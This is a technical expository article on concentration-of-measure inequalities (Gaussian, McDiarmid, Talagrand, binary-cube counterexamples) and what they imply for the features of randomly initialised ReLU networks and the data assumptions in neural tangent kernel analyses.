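# Lipschitz concentration for the features of random neural networks

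## What it means for a network's features to stay close to their mean

Concentration of measure means that a function of many independent random variables is nearly constant if it changes slowly with each variable and doesn't depend heavily on any of them. Redrawing all the variables gives almost the same value. The idea goes back to Paul Lévy's work on high-dimensional spheres. Vitali Milman turned it into a general principle in the early 1970s while studying the geometry of Banach spaces, and probabilists, including Michel Talagrand, later extended it well beyond geometry.

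A neural network with randomly drawn weights is also a function of many random variables. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, called the features. Concentration makes these features nearly the same for every input in one sense but not in another, and the simplest example shows both.

### The length of a Gaussian vector

The squared length of a vector x of d independent standard Gaussian numbers is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Taking the square root divides that fluctuation by about 2√d, so the length is about √d with a standard deviation of about 0.7, whatever d is. For d = 1000, the length is about 31.6, and roughly 95% of draws fall between 30.2 and 33.0. For d = 1,000,000, it is about 1000, and the spread is still 0.7. Speicher (2023), in *High-Dimensional Analysis*, proves an exponential bound that doesn't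 depend on d either. The probability that the length misses √d by t or more is at most 2exp(−t²/16), for t up to √d.

Although the length of x concentrates, the vector itself does not. Its mean is the zero vector, so a typical draw lies 31.6 away from the mean and almost never comes near it. Most of the confusion about network features comes from this same difference between a vector and its length, after x has passed through some layers.

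The length of x stays close to its mean because it is a Lipschitz function of x. The Lipschitz constant of a function φ, written Lip(φ), is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input, both measured in Euclidean distance. Moving x by a distance r changes its length by at most r, so the length has Lipschitz constant 1. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix, viewed as a linear map, is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants.

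For a standard Gaussian x and any real-valued Lipschitz φ,

P(|φ(x) − Eφ(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(2 Lip(φ)²)) for every t ≥ 0.

A deviation probability of at most 2exp(−ct²) for every t is a sub-Gaussian tail, meaning that it falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, up to constants. Other distributions have the same property with a different constant. In general, a random vector x has Lipschitz concentration if there is a single constant c > 0 such that P(|φ(x) − Eφ(x)| > t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²/Lip(φ)²) for every Lipschitz φ and every t > 0. For the theory to be useful in high dimensions, c must not shrink as d grows.

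Papers state this property using different conventions. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) requires every 1-Lipschitz function of the vector to be sub-Gaussian with parameter κ. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) allows a general constant in front of the exponential where the definition above has a 2. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) scales its inputs to length about 1 instead of √d, which puts a factor d into the exponent. These differences don't change the substance of the property, but a proof that uses one lemma from each scaling will be off by a factor of √d somewhere.

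### The network and its initialisation

A fully connected network of depth L passes an input x with d coordinates through L layers. Write n_k for the width of layer k, that is, its number of neurons, and set n_0 = d and f_0(x) = x. The hidden layers k = 1, …, L − 1 compute

f_k(x) = σ(W_kᵀ f_{k−1}(x)),

where W_k is an n_{k−1} × n_k matrix of weights and the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. The function f_k is the feature map of layer k. The last layer applies its weights and no activation, and returns a single number. The usual activation here is ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. It has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does the map that applies it to a whole vector. This is the network that Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse. It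 has no bias terms.

At initialisation the entries of W_k are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance β_k². A short calculation shows how to choose the variance. Hold f_{k−1}(x) fixed and draw W_k. Each neuron of layer k then receives a Gaussian number with variance β_k²‖f_{k−1}(x)‖². ReLU wipes out the negative half of the distribution, which halves the expected square. Summing over the n_k neurons gives

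E‖f_k(x)‖² = (n_k β_k²/2) ‖f_{k−1}(x)‖².

He initialisation sets β_k² = 2/n_{k−1}, so layer k multiplies the expected squared length by n_k/n_{k−1}. If the widths are equal, the expected squared length is the same at every layer. If they differ, an input of squared length about d produces features of squared length about n_k at layer k, so a typical neuron's activation is of order 1 at every layer.

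### Weights drawn once, inputs drawn afresh

Both the weights and the inputs are random. The weights are drawn once, at initialisation, and then stay fixed, while each input is a new draw from the data distribution. When we make a probabilistic statement about the features, we therefore have to specify which draw the probability refers to.

The data mean of the features, μ_k = E_x f_k(x), averages over inputs with the weights held fixed, so it is a random vector that depends on the weights. Averaging over the weights as well gives a vector whose coordinates are all equal, because the neurons in a layer are identically distributed. A proof that swaps one mean for the other can fail. In a wide ReLU network with He initialisation, subtracting the fully averaged vector leaves 1 − 1/π, or about 68%, of the features' squared length, and this share does not shrink with depth. The distance to μ_k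 does shrink with depth, though slowly.

Suppose a lemma holds with probability 0.99 over weights and inputs jointly. One network in a hundred might fail on every input, or every network might fail on one input in a hundred. The difference matters to someone with a single network. By Markov's inequality, if the joint failure probability is p, then with probability at least 1 − √p over the weights, the network fails on at most a fraction √p of inputs. For p = 0.01 this is a weak guarantee: at least nine networks in ten each succeed on at least nine inputs in ten. For p = exp(−cn), taking the square root only halves the exponent, which is why papers with exponentially small failure probabilities switch freely between the joint and per-network forms.

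*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) is a good model of how to separate the randomness of the weights from that of the input x. Its lemmas cover smooth activations rather than ReLU, and each one specifies whether its probability is over the weights alone or over the weights and x. In the typical argument, the feature map has a Lipschitz constant of order 1 with probability at least 1 − C exp(−c n_{L−1}) over the weights. Lipschitz concentration is then applied to the input, with the weights fixed at any values for which that bound holds. The paper's data assumption also introduces the constant c before the function φ. Nguyen and colleagues introduce them in the opposite order, which read literally would let c depend on φ, although they call the constant "absolute", which makes it clear enough that no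 such dependence is intended.

Ganguly, Metya and colleagues, in *Activation Functions Control Finite-Width Concentration in Wide Neural Networks*, study how much the kernel of a finite random network fluctuates from one draw of the weights to the next, and find that the growth of the activation function controls the tail of these fluctuations. Adamczak (2025), in *Concentration of measure for non-linear random matrices with applications to neural networks*, lets the weights and the whole data matrix vary together.

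### Three claims that sound alike

Fix the weights, and let x be a fresh input. "The features concentrate around their mean" can then stand for any of these:

- (a) A scalar Lipschitz function of the features, φ(f_k(x)), is nearly constant over inputs.
- (b) The distance ‖f_k(x) − μ_k‖ from the features to their data mean is nearly constant over inputs, and it is not small.
- (c) The feature vector f_k(x) itself lies near μ_k, at a distance much smaller than its own length.

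The standard lemmas give (a) and (b). They do not give (c).

Claim (a) follows almost directly from the definitions. As a composition, the map from x to φ(f_k(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most Lip(φ)·Lip(f_k). So if the data distribution has Lipschitz concentration, the probability that φ(f_k(x)) differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2exp(−ct²/(Lip(φ)² Lip(f_k)²)). The difficult step is bounding Lip(f_k).

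The fluctuations are of order Lip(φ)·Lip(f_k), so a quantity is "nearly constant" only if it is much larger than that. When Lip(f_k) is of order 1, the length ‖f_k(x)‖, which is about √n_k, fluctuates by order 1, so its relative fluctuation is small. The average activation across the layer has Lipschitz constant 1/√n_k as a function of the features, so it fluctuates by order 1/√n_k around a value of order 1. The activation of a single neuron, like the length, is a 1-Lipschitz function of the features, but its value and its fluctuations are both of order 1, so claim (a) is true but gives almost no information about the neuron. Speicher makes the same contrast for Gaussian inputs, where the average of the d squared coordinates and the square of the first coordinate both have mean 1, but only the average concentrates around 1 as d grows.

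This is also why (a) cannot be strengthened to (c). Let f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) − μ_k be the centred features. Under (a), the component of f̃_k(x) along any fixed unit vector u is of order 1. But there are n_k perpendicular directions, and n_k squared components of order 1 add up to a squared length of order n_k. So f_k(x) can be a distance of order √n_k from its mean even though its deviation in any direction chosen in advance is only of order 1. A proof can take u to be the direction of the features of a second, independent input, but not the direction of f̃_k(x) itself, because that direction depends on x and the bound holds only for fixed u.

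The first half of claim (b), that the distance to μ_k is nearly constant, follows from (a) because this distance is a 1-Lipschitz function of the features. The second half, that the constant is large, requires a lower bound on the average squared distance. Nguyen and colleagues give one for ReLU, and Bombari and colleagues give one for smooth activations. For ReLU networks under He initialisation, the features, their data mean and the centred features therefore all have length of order √n_k. With standard Gaussian inputs, d = 1000 and a first layer of 1000 neurons, the features have length about 31.6 and are about 26 away from their mean.

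Claim (c) is false at layer 0, where the features are the inputs, and the figures just given show that it is still false at layer 1, but it gradually becomes true with more layers. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) tracks the angle between the features of two inputs through a random ReLU network. In the limit of infinite width, the angle shrinks like 1/k at layer k. At finite width n, there is an additional factor of about exp(−1/n) per layer, so in a network 1000 neurons wide, it takes 1000 layers for this factor to shrink the angle by a factor of e. When all the angles are small, every feature vector lies near μ_k, because the lengths are nearly equal by (a). This doesn't contradict (b), because the lemmas behind (b) treat the depth as fixed, and their hidden constants can get worse as the depth grows.

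### Why theorists of training want (a) and (b)

For training, (b) is a better result than (c). If every input had the same features, no choice of weights in the later layers could fit different labels to different inputs. Jakub and Nica saw a milder form of this across 45 architectures, each trained for one pass over three image datasets. Architectures with smaller predicted angles at initialisation tended to end with lower test accuracy.

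Given N data points, the neural tangent kernel is the N × N matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, one gradient per data point. Let λ be its smallest eigenvalue, and let Φ be half the sum of squared errors on the data. Nguyen and colleagues note that the squared length of the gradient of Φ is then at least 2λΦ. So while λ stays above some positive number, gradient descent cannot stall at a point where the error is still positive. According to Bombari and colleagues, convergence proofs usually show first that the kernel is well conditioned at initialisation, and then that it has not changed much by the time the error reaches zero.

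Feature concentration is used in the first step, which requires the centred features of the data points to be long and to point in clearly different directions. Claim (b) shows that they are long. Their directions differ because, by claim (a), the inner product of the centred features of two independent inputs is typically of order √n_k, while their squared lengths are of order n_k, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If (c) held exactly, all entries of the conjugate kernel, the matrix of inner products between the uncentred features, would be equal, and its smallest eigenvalue would be zero.

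A proof of (a) or (b) has five steps. The first is to choose a concentration inequality that suits the source of randomness, since Gaussian variables, bounded variables and points on a sphere each have their own. The second is to check that the data distribution satisfies this inequality with a constant that does not depend on d. The third is to bound the Lipschitz constant of f_k. The product of the operator norms of W_1, …, W_k is the obvious first bound to try, but it is not the best one for ReLU. The fourth step is to show that the random weights satisfy the chosen bound with high probability. The fifth is to fix such weights and apply the inequality to the input, adding the two failure probabilities if the final statement is to hold jointly over the weights and the input.

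## Choosing a concentration inequality for the source of randomness

The same Lipschitz function can be nearly constant for Gaussian variables but vary considerably for coin flips. Let F be a real-valued function of n independent random variables X = (X_1, …, X_n), with Lipschitz constant K. To apply a bound to the features, we fix the weights and let X be the input, so n = d and F(x) = φ(f_k(x)). To apply it to a layer's weights, we fix the input and let X be the entries of W_k. All probabilities below are over X alone.

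Most of the differences between the inequalities come from the size of one sum, which adds up the squared change in F from changing each of the n variables separately. For small changes in continuous variables, the squared length of the gradient governs this sum and is at most K² for every n, but the sum can be as large as nK² for variables that jump between two values.

### Gaussian variables

For independent standard Gaussians X_1, …, X_n, the bound already stated for Lipschitz functions reads, in this notation,

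P(|F(X) − EF(X)| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(2K²)).

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, prove this by what they call the entropy method. For a positive random variable Y, define the entropy Ent(Y) = E[Y log Y] − EY · log EY. It is zero when Y is constant and positive otherwise. The Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality, which Leonard Gross proved in the 1970s while working on quantum field theory, bounds entropy by the gradient. For every smooth function g,

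Ent(g(X)²) ≤ 2E‖∇g(X)‖².

The proof of the log-Sobolev inequality starts from a single coin flip. If g takes the values a and b with probability 1/2 each, then Ent(g²) ≤ (a − b)²/2. To prove this, assume a ≥ b ≥ 0, which is the worst case, and hold b fixed. The left side minus the right side is a concave function of a, and both it and its derivative vanish at a = b, so it is never positive. Subadditivity of entropy extends this to many coins. If Y is a function of n independent variables, Ent(Y) is at most the expected sum of the n entropies obtained by letting one variable vary while the others stay fixed.

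Let S be the sum of m independent random signs, divided by √m. Flipping one sign moves S by 2/√m and changes g(S) by about 2g′(S)/√m. The m squared changes add up to about 4g′(S)², and half of that is 2g′(S)². As m grows, the distribution of S approaches a standard Gaussian by the central limit theorem, which gives the inequality for n = 1. Applying subadditivity again extends it to n Gaussians, because the squared partial derivatives add up to ‖∇g‖².

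Herbst's argument turns this into a bound on the moment generating function M(λ) = E exp(λF). Put g = exp(λF/2), whose gradient is (λ/2)exp(λF/2)∇F. Since ‖∇F‖ ≤ K, the right side of the log-Sobolev inequality is at most (λ²K²/2)M(λ). The left side is the entropy of exp(λF), which is λM′(λ) − M(λ) log M(λ). So

λM′(λ) − M(λ) log M(λ) ≤ (λ²K²/2) M(λ).

Divide by λ²M(λ). The left side becomes the derivative of (log M(λ))/λ, and the right side becomes K²/2. As λ tends to 0, (log M(λ))/λ tends to EF, so integrating from 0 to λ gives log M(λ) ≤ λEF + λ²K²/2. In other words,

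E exp(λ(F − EF)) ≤ exp(λ²K²/2) for every λ > 0.

The last step is the Chernoff bound. By Markov's inequality, P(F − EF ≥ t) is at most exp(λ²K²/2 − λt). Minimizing over λ gives λ = t/K² and the bound exp(−t²/(2K²)). Applying the same bound to −F and adding the two probabilities gives the factor 2.

A ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks, and a proof that uses Herbst's argument should deal with this. Averaging F over a Gaussian perturbation of x with standard deviation δ in each coordinate gives a smooth function that still has Lipschitz constant at most K and differs from F by at most δK√n. The concentration bound for F follows by letting δ tend to 0 with n fixed.

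This proof gives a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension n, since neither the log-Sobolev constant nor the bound on the gradient grows with n. The constant is 2 for any number of Gaussians, because subadditivity combines the one-variable inequalities without increasing it. The gradient has n components, but if the function is K-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, the whole gradient has length at most K. The squares of the n partial derivatives therefore sum to at most K², so if one derivative is close to K in absolute value, the others must be small.

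When K = 1, the bound implies that F is within 2.72 of its mean with probability at least 95%, for any n. For F(x) = x_1, the actual distance for 95% probability is 1.96. The tail of this F is exactly Gaussian, so the 2 in the denominator of the exponent can't be made smaller.

If the variables have variance β², K becomes βK. If they are correlated and X = AZ with Z standard Gaussian, K is multiplied by the operator norm of A. Under He initialisation, the entries of W_k have variance 2/n_{k−1}, so a K-Lipschitz function of them has fluctuations of order at most K√(2/n_{k−1}). This works for one layer at a time. The output is not a Lipschitz function of all the weights together, because it contains products of weights from different layers, and its tail can be heavier than Gaussian.

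### The isoperimetric route, and mean versus median

There is an older proof by geometry. Among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces have the smallest t-neighbourhood, meaning the set of points within distance t. Borell, and independently Tsirelson and Sudakov, proved this in the mid-1970s. Let m be a median of F and let A be the set where F ≤ m. Its probability is at least 1/2. Every point within distance t of A has F ≤ m + Kt, so F can exceed m + Kt only outside the t-neighbourhood of A. The half-space with probability 1/2 shows how large that exterior can be:

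P(F(X) > m + Kt) ≤ P(Z > t), where Z is one standard Gaussian.

This is sharper than the entropy bound. At t = 2 the right side is 2.3%, while the one-sided entropy bound around the mean is exp(−2), or 13.5%. The same argument works on the sphere, where Lévy showed that spherical caps have the smallest neighbourhoods. For X uniform on the sphere of radius √n, it gives P(|F − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−(n − 1)t²/(2nK²)), and the constant again doesn't get worse as n grows.

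The geometric proof gives concentration around the median and the entropy proof gives it around the mean. The mean and median of any random variable differ by at most its standard deviation, and for a K-Lipschitz function of standard Gaussians that is at most K. So if |F − m| > t, then |F − EF| > t − K. For t ≥ 2K we have t − K ≥ t/2, and the bound around the mean gives

P(|F − m| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(8K²)).

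For smaller t the bound is trivial because the right side exceeds 1. The same kind of argument covers any distribution with Lipschitz concentration. Adamczak assumes concentration around the median and switches to the mean where convenient, and Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, leaves the equivalence of the two forms as an exercise. A proof with an unspecified constant c can use either form, but one with explicit constants must account for the loss in the constants when switching.

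### Bounded variables and McDiarmid's inequality

Many inputs are bounded rather than Gaussian, and here it is easy to pick the wrong inequality. The most general choice is McDiarmid's, also known as the bounded differences inequality. Suppose that changing the i-th variable alone, in any way, changes F by at most c_i. Then for independent variables with any distributions at all,

P(|F(X) − EF(X)| > t) ≤ 2exp(−2t²/(c_1² + … + c_n²)).

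In the classical proof, we reveal the variables one at a time and track the conditional mean of F. Once X_1, …, X_{i−1} are known, revealing X_i shifts the conditional mean by a random amount Δ_i that has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most c_i. Hoeffding's lemma then gives E exp(λΔ_i) ≤ exp(λ²c_i²/8). Multiplying these bounds and optimising over λ, as in the Gaussian case, gives the result.

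McDiarmid's inequality is much weaker for a K-Lipschitz function F of n independent variables in [0, 1]. Changing one coordinate moves x by at most 1, so the Lipschitz property guarantees only c_i ≤ K. The sum of squares is then at most nK², and the bound becomes 2exp(−2t²/(nK²)), which is weaker than the Gaussian one by a factor of order √n in t. For n = 10,000, it puts F within 136K of its mean with probability at least 95%. This is true but useless, because the cube has diameter √n = 100, so F is always within 100K of its mean.

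The loss comes from treating the n changes separately and letting each be as large as K. There is no loss when the function depends evenly on its coordinates. For example, the average of the n coordinates has K = 1/√n and c_i = 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives the correct order for its fluctuations, 1/√n.

The inequality also works when the variables are whole data points or whole rows of a matrix. Boucheron and colleagues apply it to the eigenvalues of an n × n Hermitian matrix whose rows, up to the diagonal, are independent. Replacing one such row and the matching column changes the matrix by a term of rank at most 2, so the fraction of eigenvalues below a given threshold changes by at most 2/n. That fraction is therefore within t of its mean with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nt²/2), regardless of the size of the entries.

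### Convex functions and Talagrand's inequality

For bounded variables, convexity removes the factor √n. Let X_1, …, X_n be independent with values in [0, 1], let F be convex and K-Lipschitz, and let m be a median of F(X). Then

P(|F(X) − m| ≥ t) ≤ 4exp(−t²/(4K²)).

*Notes on Talagrand's inequalities* (Cook, 2012) gives this form for K = 1. If the variables lie in an interval of length ℓ, K becomes ℓK, so for values in [−1, 1] the exponent is −t²/(16K²). Papers that work with random signs but use the constant for [0, 1] are off by a factor of 4 in the exponent. The upper tail has a slightly better bound around the mean, P(F > EF + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2K²)), which only requires F to be convex in each variable separately.

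The proof of that upper tail uses convexity to bound how much F can drop when one coordinate changes. Let F_i(x) be the minimum of F when the i-th coordinate varies over [0, 1] and the other coordinates stay fixed. The graph of a convex function lies above its tangents, so the drop F(x) − F_i(x) is at most |∂F/∂x_i| at x. The sum of the squared drops over i is therefore at most ‖∇F(x)‖² ≤ K². With this bound, Herbst's argument works with a variant of the log-Sobolev inequality that holds for arbitrary independent variables.

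Both tails together come from a more general theorem about sets, which Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, developed as part of a theory of concentration for independent variables. Take a set A and a point x. Give each coordinate a weight α_i ≥ 0, with α_1² + … + α_n² = 1, and measure how far x is from A by the least total weight of coordinates that must change to bring x into A. The convex distance d_T(x, A) is the largest value of this over all choices of weights. The weights may depend on x, which is where the strength of the theorem lies. As *Talagrand's Concentration Inequality* (2006) states it,

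P(X ∈ A) · P(d_T(X, A) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/4).

*Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019) gives a stronger form, E exp(d_T(X, A)²/4) ≤ 1/P(X ∈ A), which implies the tail bound by Markov's inequality. The constant in the exponent depends on the method of proof, so it helps to check which proof a text gives. Boucheron and colleagues announce the exponent t²/4, but their entropy proof gives only t²/10. They obtain t²/4 later, using optimal transport.

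To get from sets to functions, suppose A is a convex subset of the unit cube, and let Y be a random point of A with any distribution. The mean EY lies in A because A is convex, and its j-th coordinate differs from x_j by at most the probability that Y_j ≠ x_j. So the Euclidean distance from x to A is at most the length of the vector of these probabilities. By a minimax theorem, the minimum of this length over all distributions of Y is exactly d_T(x, A), so the Euclidean distance is at most the convex distance.

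Let A be the set where F ≤ s, which is convex if F is. Since F(x) ≤ s + K d_T(x, A), Talagrand's theorem gives P(F ≥ s + t) · P(F ≤ s) ≤ exp(−t²/(4K²)). Taking s = m bounds the upper tail by 2exp(−t²/(4K²)), and taking s = m − t gives the same bound for the lower tail. The argument uses the convexity of F only to show that A is convex, so it also covers quasi-convex functions.

The inequality is useful for weights because norms are convex. Cook's first application is to the operator norm of a Hermitian matrix, which is a convex 1-Lipschitz function of the entries. If a network's initial weights are independent and bounded instead of Gaussian, the operator norm of each weight matrix still concentrates as well as it would for Gaussian weights, up to constants.

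### Uniform variables need no convexity

Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian Z. Then Φ(Z) is uniform on [0, 1]. The derivative of Φ is the Gaussian density, which is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector is therefore a map with Lipschitz constant 0.40, and it turns the Gaussian vector into a uniform point of the cube. For X uniform on [0, 1]^n and any K-Lipschitz F, convex or not, F(X) has the distribution of a (K/√(2π))-Lipschitz function of Gaussians, so

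P(|F(X) − EF(X)| > t) ≤ 2exp(−πt²/K²).

With n = 10,000, F is within 1.08K of its mean with probability 95%. McDiarmid's inequality gave 136K for the same function and variables, and Talagrand's gives 4.2K around the median when F is convex. For an interval of length ℓ, K again becomes ℓK. Vershynin proves concentration on the continuous cube this way in an exercise. Adamczak proves it from the log-Sobolev inequality for a uniform variable on (−1, 1), which extends to a vector of independent copies with the same constant.

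The same method works for any distribution on an interval where its density is at least some δ > 0, because the map that turns a standard Gaussian into such a variable has slope at most 1/(δ√(2π)). It doesn't work for a coin flip. A coin flip can be written as the sign of a Gaussian, but the sign function jumps, and no Lipschitz function can replace it because a continuous function of a Gaussian that takes two values must also take every value between them.

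### A Lipschitz function that fluctuates on the binary cube

No other method would avoid this failure. Let X be uniform on {0, 1}^d with d even, and let A be the set of points with at most d/2 ones. Let F(x) be the Euclidean distance from x to A. Like any distance to a set, F has Lipschitz constant 1.

If x has at most d/2 ones, F(x) = 0. If x has d/2 + j ones, the nearest points of A come from turning j ones into zeros. That changes j coordinates by 1 each, so F(x) = √j. The number of ones has mean d/2 and standard deviation √d/2, so j is typically of order √d, and F is of order d^(1/4).

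For d = 10,000, the number of ones has standard deviation 50. Slightly more than half of all points have F = 0, while about one point in six has at least 5,050 ones and so lies at distance at least √50 ≈ 7.1. The standard deviation of F is about 3.4, and it rises to about 34 at d = 100,000,000. For a 1-Lipschitz function of Gaussians, it would be at most 1 in both cases. The median of F is 0, but its mean is 2.9 at d = 10,000, and the gap between them grows like d^(1/4).

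With this F, the constant c in the definition of Lipschitz concentration is at most about 15/√d, so no single c works for every d.

The problem is that the squared one-variable changes of F can have a large sum. At a point with d/2 + 1 ones, F equals 1, and changing any of these ones to a zero lowers F to 0, so the sum is at least d/2 + 1. In a continuous setting, the squared partial derivatives of a 1-Lipschitz function add up to at most 1. On the cube, each flip is a jump of length 1, and the Lipschitz condition limits each jump separately.

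It also follows that a log-Sobolev inequality with a dimension-free constant is not enough if its "gradient" is made of differences between neighbouring vertices. The binary cube satisfies such an inequality, and the Gaussian one above was derived from it. Independent coordinates with sub-Gaussian tails are not enough either, since coin flips have both properties.

The distance does concentrate if we measure it to the convex hull of A instead of to A. The hull consists of the points of the solid cube whose coordinates add up to at most d/2. From a vertex with 5,050 ones, we reach the nearest point of the hull by lowering each of those coordinates by 50/5,050, so the distance to the hull is 0.70, compared with 7.1 to A. The distance to the hull is a convex function, and its fluctuations are of order 1, as Talagrand's inequality guarantees.

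Adamczak cites a theorem of Gozlan that explains the failure in terms of the distribution of a single coordinate. Independent copies of a random variable have Lipschitz concentration with a constant that doesn't depend on the number of copies if and only if the variable satisfies Talagrand's transport-entropy inequality. That inequality bounds the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the variable's distribution and any other by a constant times their relative entropy. A fair coin violates it. Changing the probability of heads to 1/2 + ε moves mass ε over distance 1, so the squared distance is ε. The relative entropy is only about 2ε², so no constant C satisfies ε ≤ 2Cε² for all small ε > 0.

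The distance to A is, up to constants, the worst case. By a theorem of Harper, sets of the form "at most so many ones" have the smallest neighbourhoods on the binary cube when distance means the number of coordinates that differ. Boucheron and colleagues derive from it that, if a set contains half of the vertices, the fraction of vertices differing from all of its points in h or more coordinates is at most about exp(−2h²/d). A Euclidean distance t means h = t². So for every K-Lipschitz F on {0, 1}^d with median m,

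P(|F(X) − m| ≥ t) ≤ about 2exp(−2t⁴/(dK⁴)).

Fluctuations on the binary cube are then at most of order K d^(1/4), compared with K in the Gaussian case and K√d from McDiarmid's inequality.

### Binary inputs to a deep network

The uniform distribution on the binary hypercube does not satisfy the Lipschitz concentration assumption of Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar or of Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, although both papers list it as an example. The assumption requires concentration for every function that is Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, with a constant that doesn't depend on d, and the distance to A is a counterexample. The continuous hypercube, which both papers also list, satisfies it, as do the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on the sphere. The theorems are unaffected for these three distributions.

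Vershynin's theorem for the binary cube gives fluctuations of order Lip(F)/√d, where Lip(F) is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the fraction of coordinates that differ. A function with Euclidean Lipschitz constant K can have Lipschitz constant Kd in that distance. For such a function, the theorem gives fluctuations of order K√d, the same as McDiarmid's inequality, despite the factor of 1/√d.

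Talagrand's inequality largely fills the gap in the first layer. Each neuron max(0, w·x) is a convex function of the input, so the length of f_1(x) and the average activation are also convex, and both concentrate for binary inputs. The component of f_1(x) along a fixed vector u is not convex if u has entries of both signs, but it is the difference of two convex functions, one for the positive entries and one for the negative. Each has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖u‖ times the operator norm of W_1, so applying the inequality to each and adding the failure probabilities shows that the component also concentrates.

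This argument does not apply even to the distance to the data mean. Suppose two neurons have opposite weights, so that their activations are max(0, z) and max(0, −z), and both activations have mean μ > 0. The squared distance to the mean is 2μ² at z = 0 but only μ² at z = μ and z = −μ, so the distance is not even quasi-convex in z.

From the second layer on, even a single neuron can be non-convex. For example, max(0, max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2)) is zero at (0, −1) and at (1, 1), but 1/2 at their midpoint. Any ReLU network can be written as a difference of two convex functions by applying max(0, p − q) = max(p, q) − q at each neuron. But this separates the positive weights from the negative ones, so they no longer cancel. An n × n Gaussian weight matrix with entries of size 1/√n has an operator norm of order 1, while its positive part has one of order √n. One extra layer therefore brings back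 the factor of √n that Talagrand's inequality was meant to remove.

For binary data and deep features, there are two options for a proof. One is to accept the weaker bound with t⁴. This bound is still exponentially small in d when the deviations of interest are proportional to √d. With t = ε√d and K = 1, it is about 2exp(−2ε⁴d). At realistic sizes, however, it is much weaker than the Gaussian bound. If d = 10,000 and the features have length about 100, the probability that the length is off by 10 or more is at most 2exp(−50) for Gaussian inputs, while the bound for binary inputs is about 0.27.

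The other option is to bound the one-flip changes directly. Write x^(i) for x with its i-th bit flipped. Boucheron and colleagues show that each tail of F(X) is at most exp(−t²/v) if, at every vertex x, the squares of the positive differences F(x) − F(x^(i)) sum to at most v. For a smooth F, a flip changes F by the partial derivative plus at most half the largest second derivative in that coordinate, so v is at most 2K² plus half the sum of the squares of these second derivatives.

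In a first layer with n_1 neurons, a smooth activation and weights of variance about 1/d, the component of the features along a fixed unit vector typically has second derivatives of order at most √n_1/d in each coordinate. The sum of their squares is then of order at most n_1/d, so the features concentrate as in the Gaussian case as long as n_1 is at most proportional to d. Deeper layers would need the same estimate for the composed map.

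Random deep networks may well concentrate far better on binary inputs than the distance to A does. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant alone can't prove this, because a ReLU network with biases and suitably chosen weights can approximate that distance arbitrarily closely.

In the table of inequalities, F has Lipschitz constant K where the condition includes a Lipschitz constant, and bounded variables lie in an interval of length ℓ.

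| Source of randomness | Condition on F | Bound on the probability of a deviation t | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians of variance β² | K-Lipschitz | 2exp(−t²/(2β²K²)), around the mean | Gaussian inputs; the weights of one layer |
| Uniform on the sphere of radius √n | K-Lipschitz | 2exp(−(n − 1)t²/(2nK²)), around the median | Inputs normalised to a fixed length |
| Independent and uniform on an interval | K-Lipschitz | 2exp(−πt²/(ℓ²K²)), around the mean | Uniform inputs or weights, at any depth |
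| Independent and bounded | Convex and K-Lipschitz | 4exp(−t²/(4ℓ²K²)), around the median | Norms of weight matrices; first-layer ReLU features |
| Independent, any distribution | Changing variable i changes F by at most c_i | 2exp(−2t²/(c_1² + … + c_n²)), around the mean | Averages over data points or over matrix rows |
| Fair coin flips | Squared one-flip drops add up to at most v | 2exp(−t²/v), around the mean | Binary inputs and smooth activations |
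| Fair coin flips with values 0 and 1 | K-Lipschitz | About 2exp(−2t⁴/(dK⁴)), around the median | Binary inputs, for deviations of order √d |

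## Checking that the data distribution concentrates

Nguyen et al. and Bombari et al. both make two assumptions about the data. The first fixes the scale by requiring the mean length E‖x‖ to be of order √d, the mean squared length E‖x‖² to be of order d, and the centred squared length E‖x − Ex‖² to be at least of order d. The second is Lipschitz concentration with a constant c that does not depend on d.

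Neither assumption is much use alone. A constant vector has Lipschitz concentration for every c, and dividing the data by √d multiplies c by d, so the value of c is only meaningful once the scale is fixed. Together the assumptions are quite restrictive. Integrating the tail bound shows that the projection u·x has variance at most 2/c for every unit vector u. The variances along d perpendicular directions add up to the centred squared length, which is at least ad for some constant a > 0, so at least acd/2 of these directions must have nonzero variance. As d grows, the two assumptions therefore rule out data in a subspace of fixed dimension and data with a fixed share of their variance in a single direction.

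### Constant first, function second

Bombari and colleagues introduce c before the function φ, while Nguyen and colleagues introduce it after. Read literally, the second wording excludes almost no data distributions.

Suppose the data lie in a set of diameter D. Then φ(x) never differs from its mean by more than D·Lip(φ). With c = (log 2)/D², the bound 2exp(−ct²/Lip(φ)²) is at least 1 for every t up to D·Lip(φ), so it holds for every φ. Pixel values between 0 and 1 give D = √d, so c is about 0.69/d. This value of c is useless for a proof, but the literal wording allows it, because c may depend on φ, and each φ is a function on ℝ^d for one particular d. Every collection of digital images would therefore qualify, and so would the binary cube.

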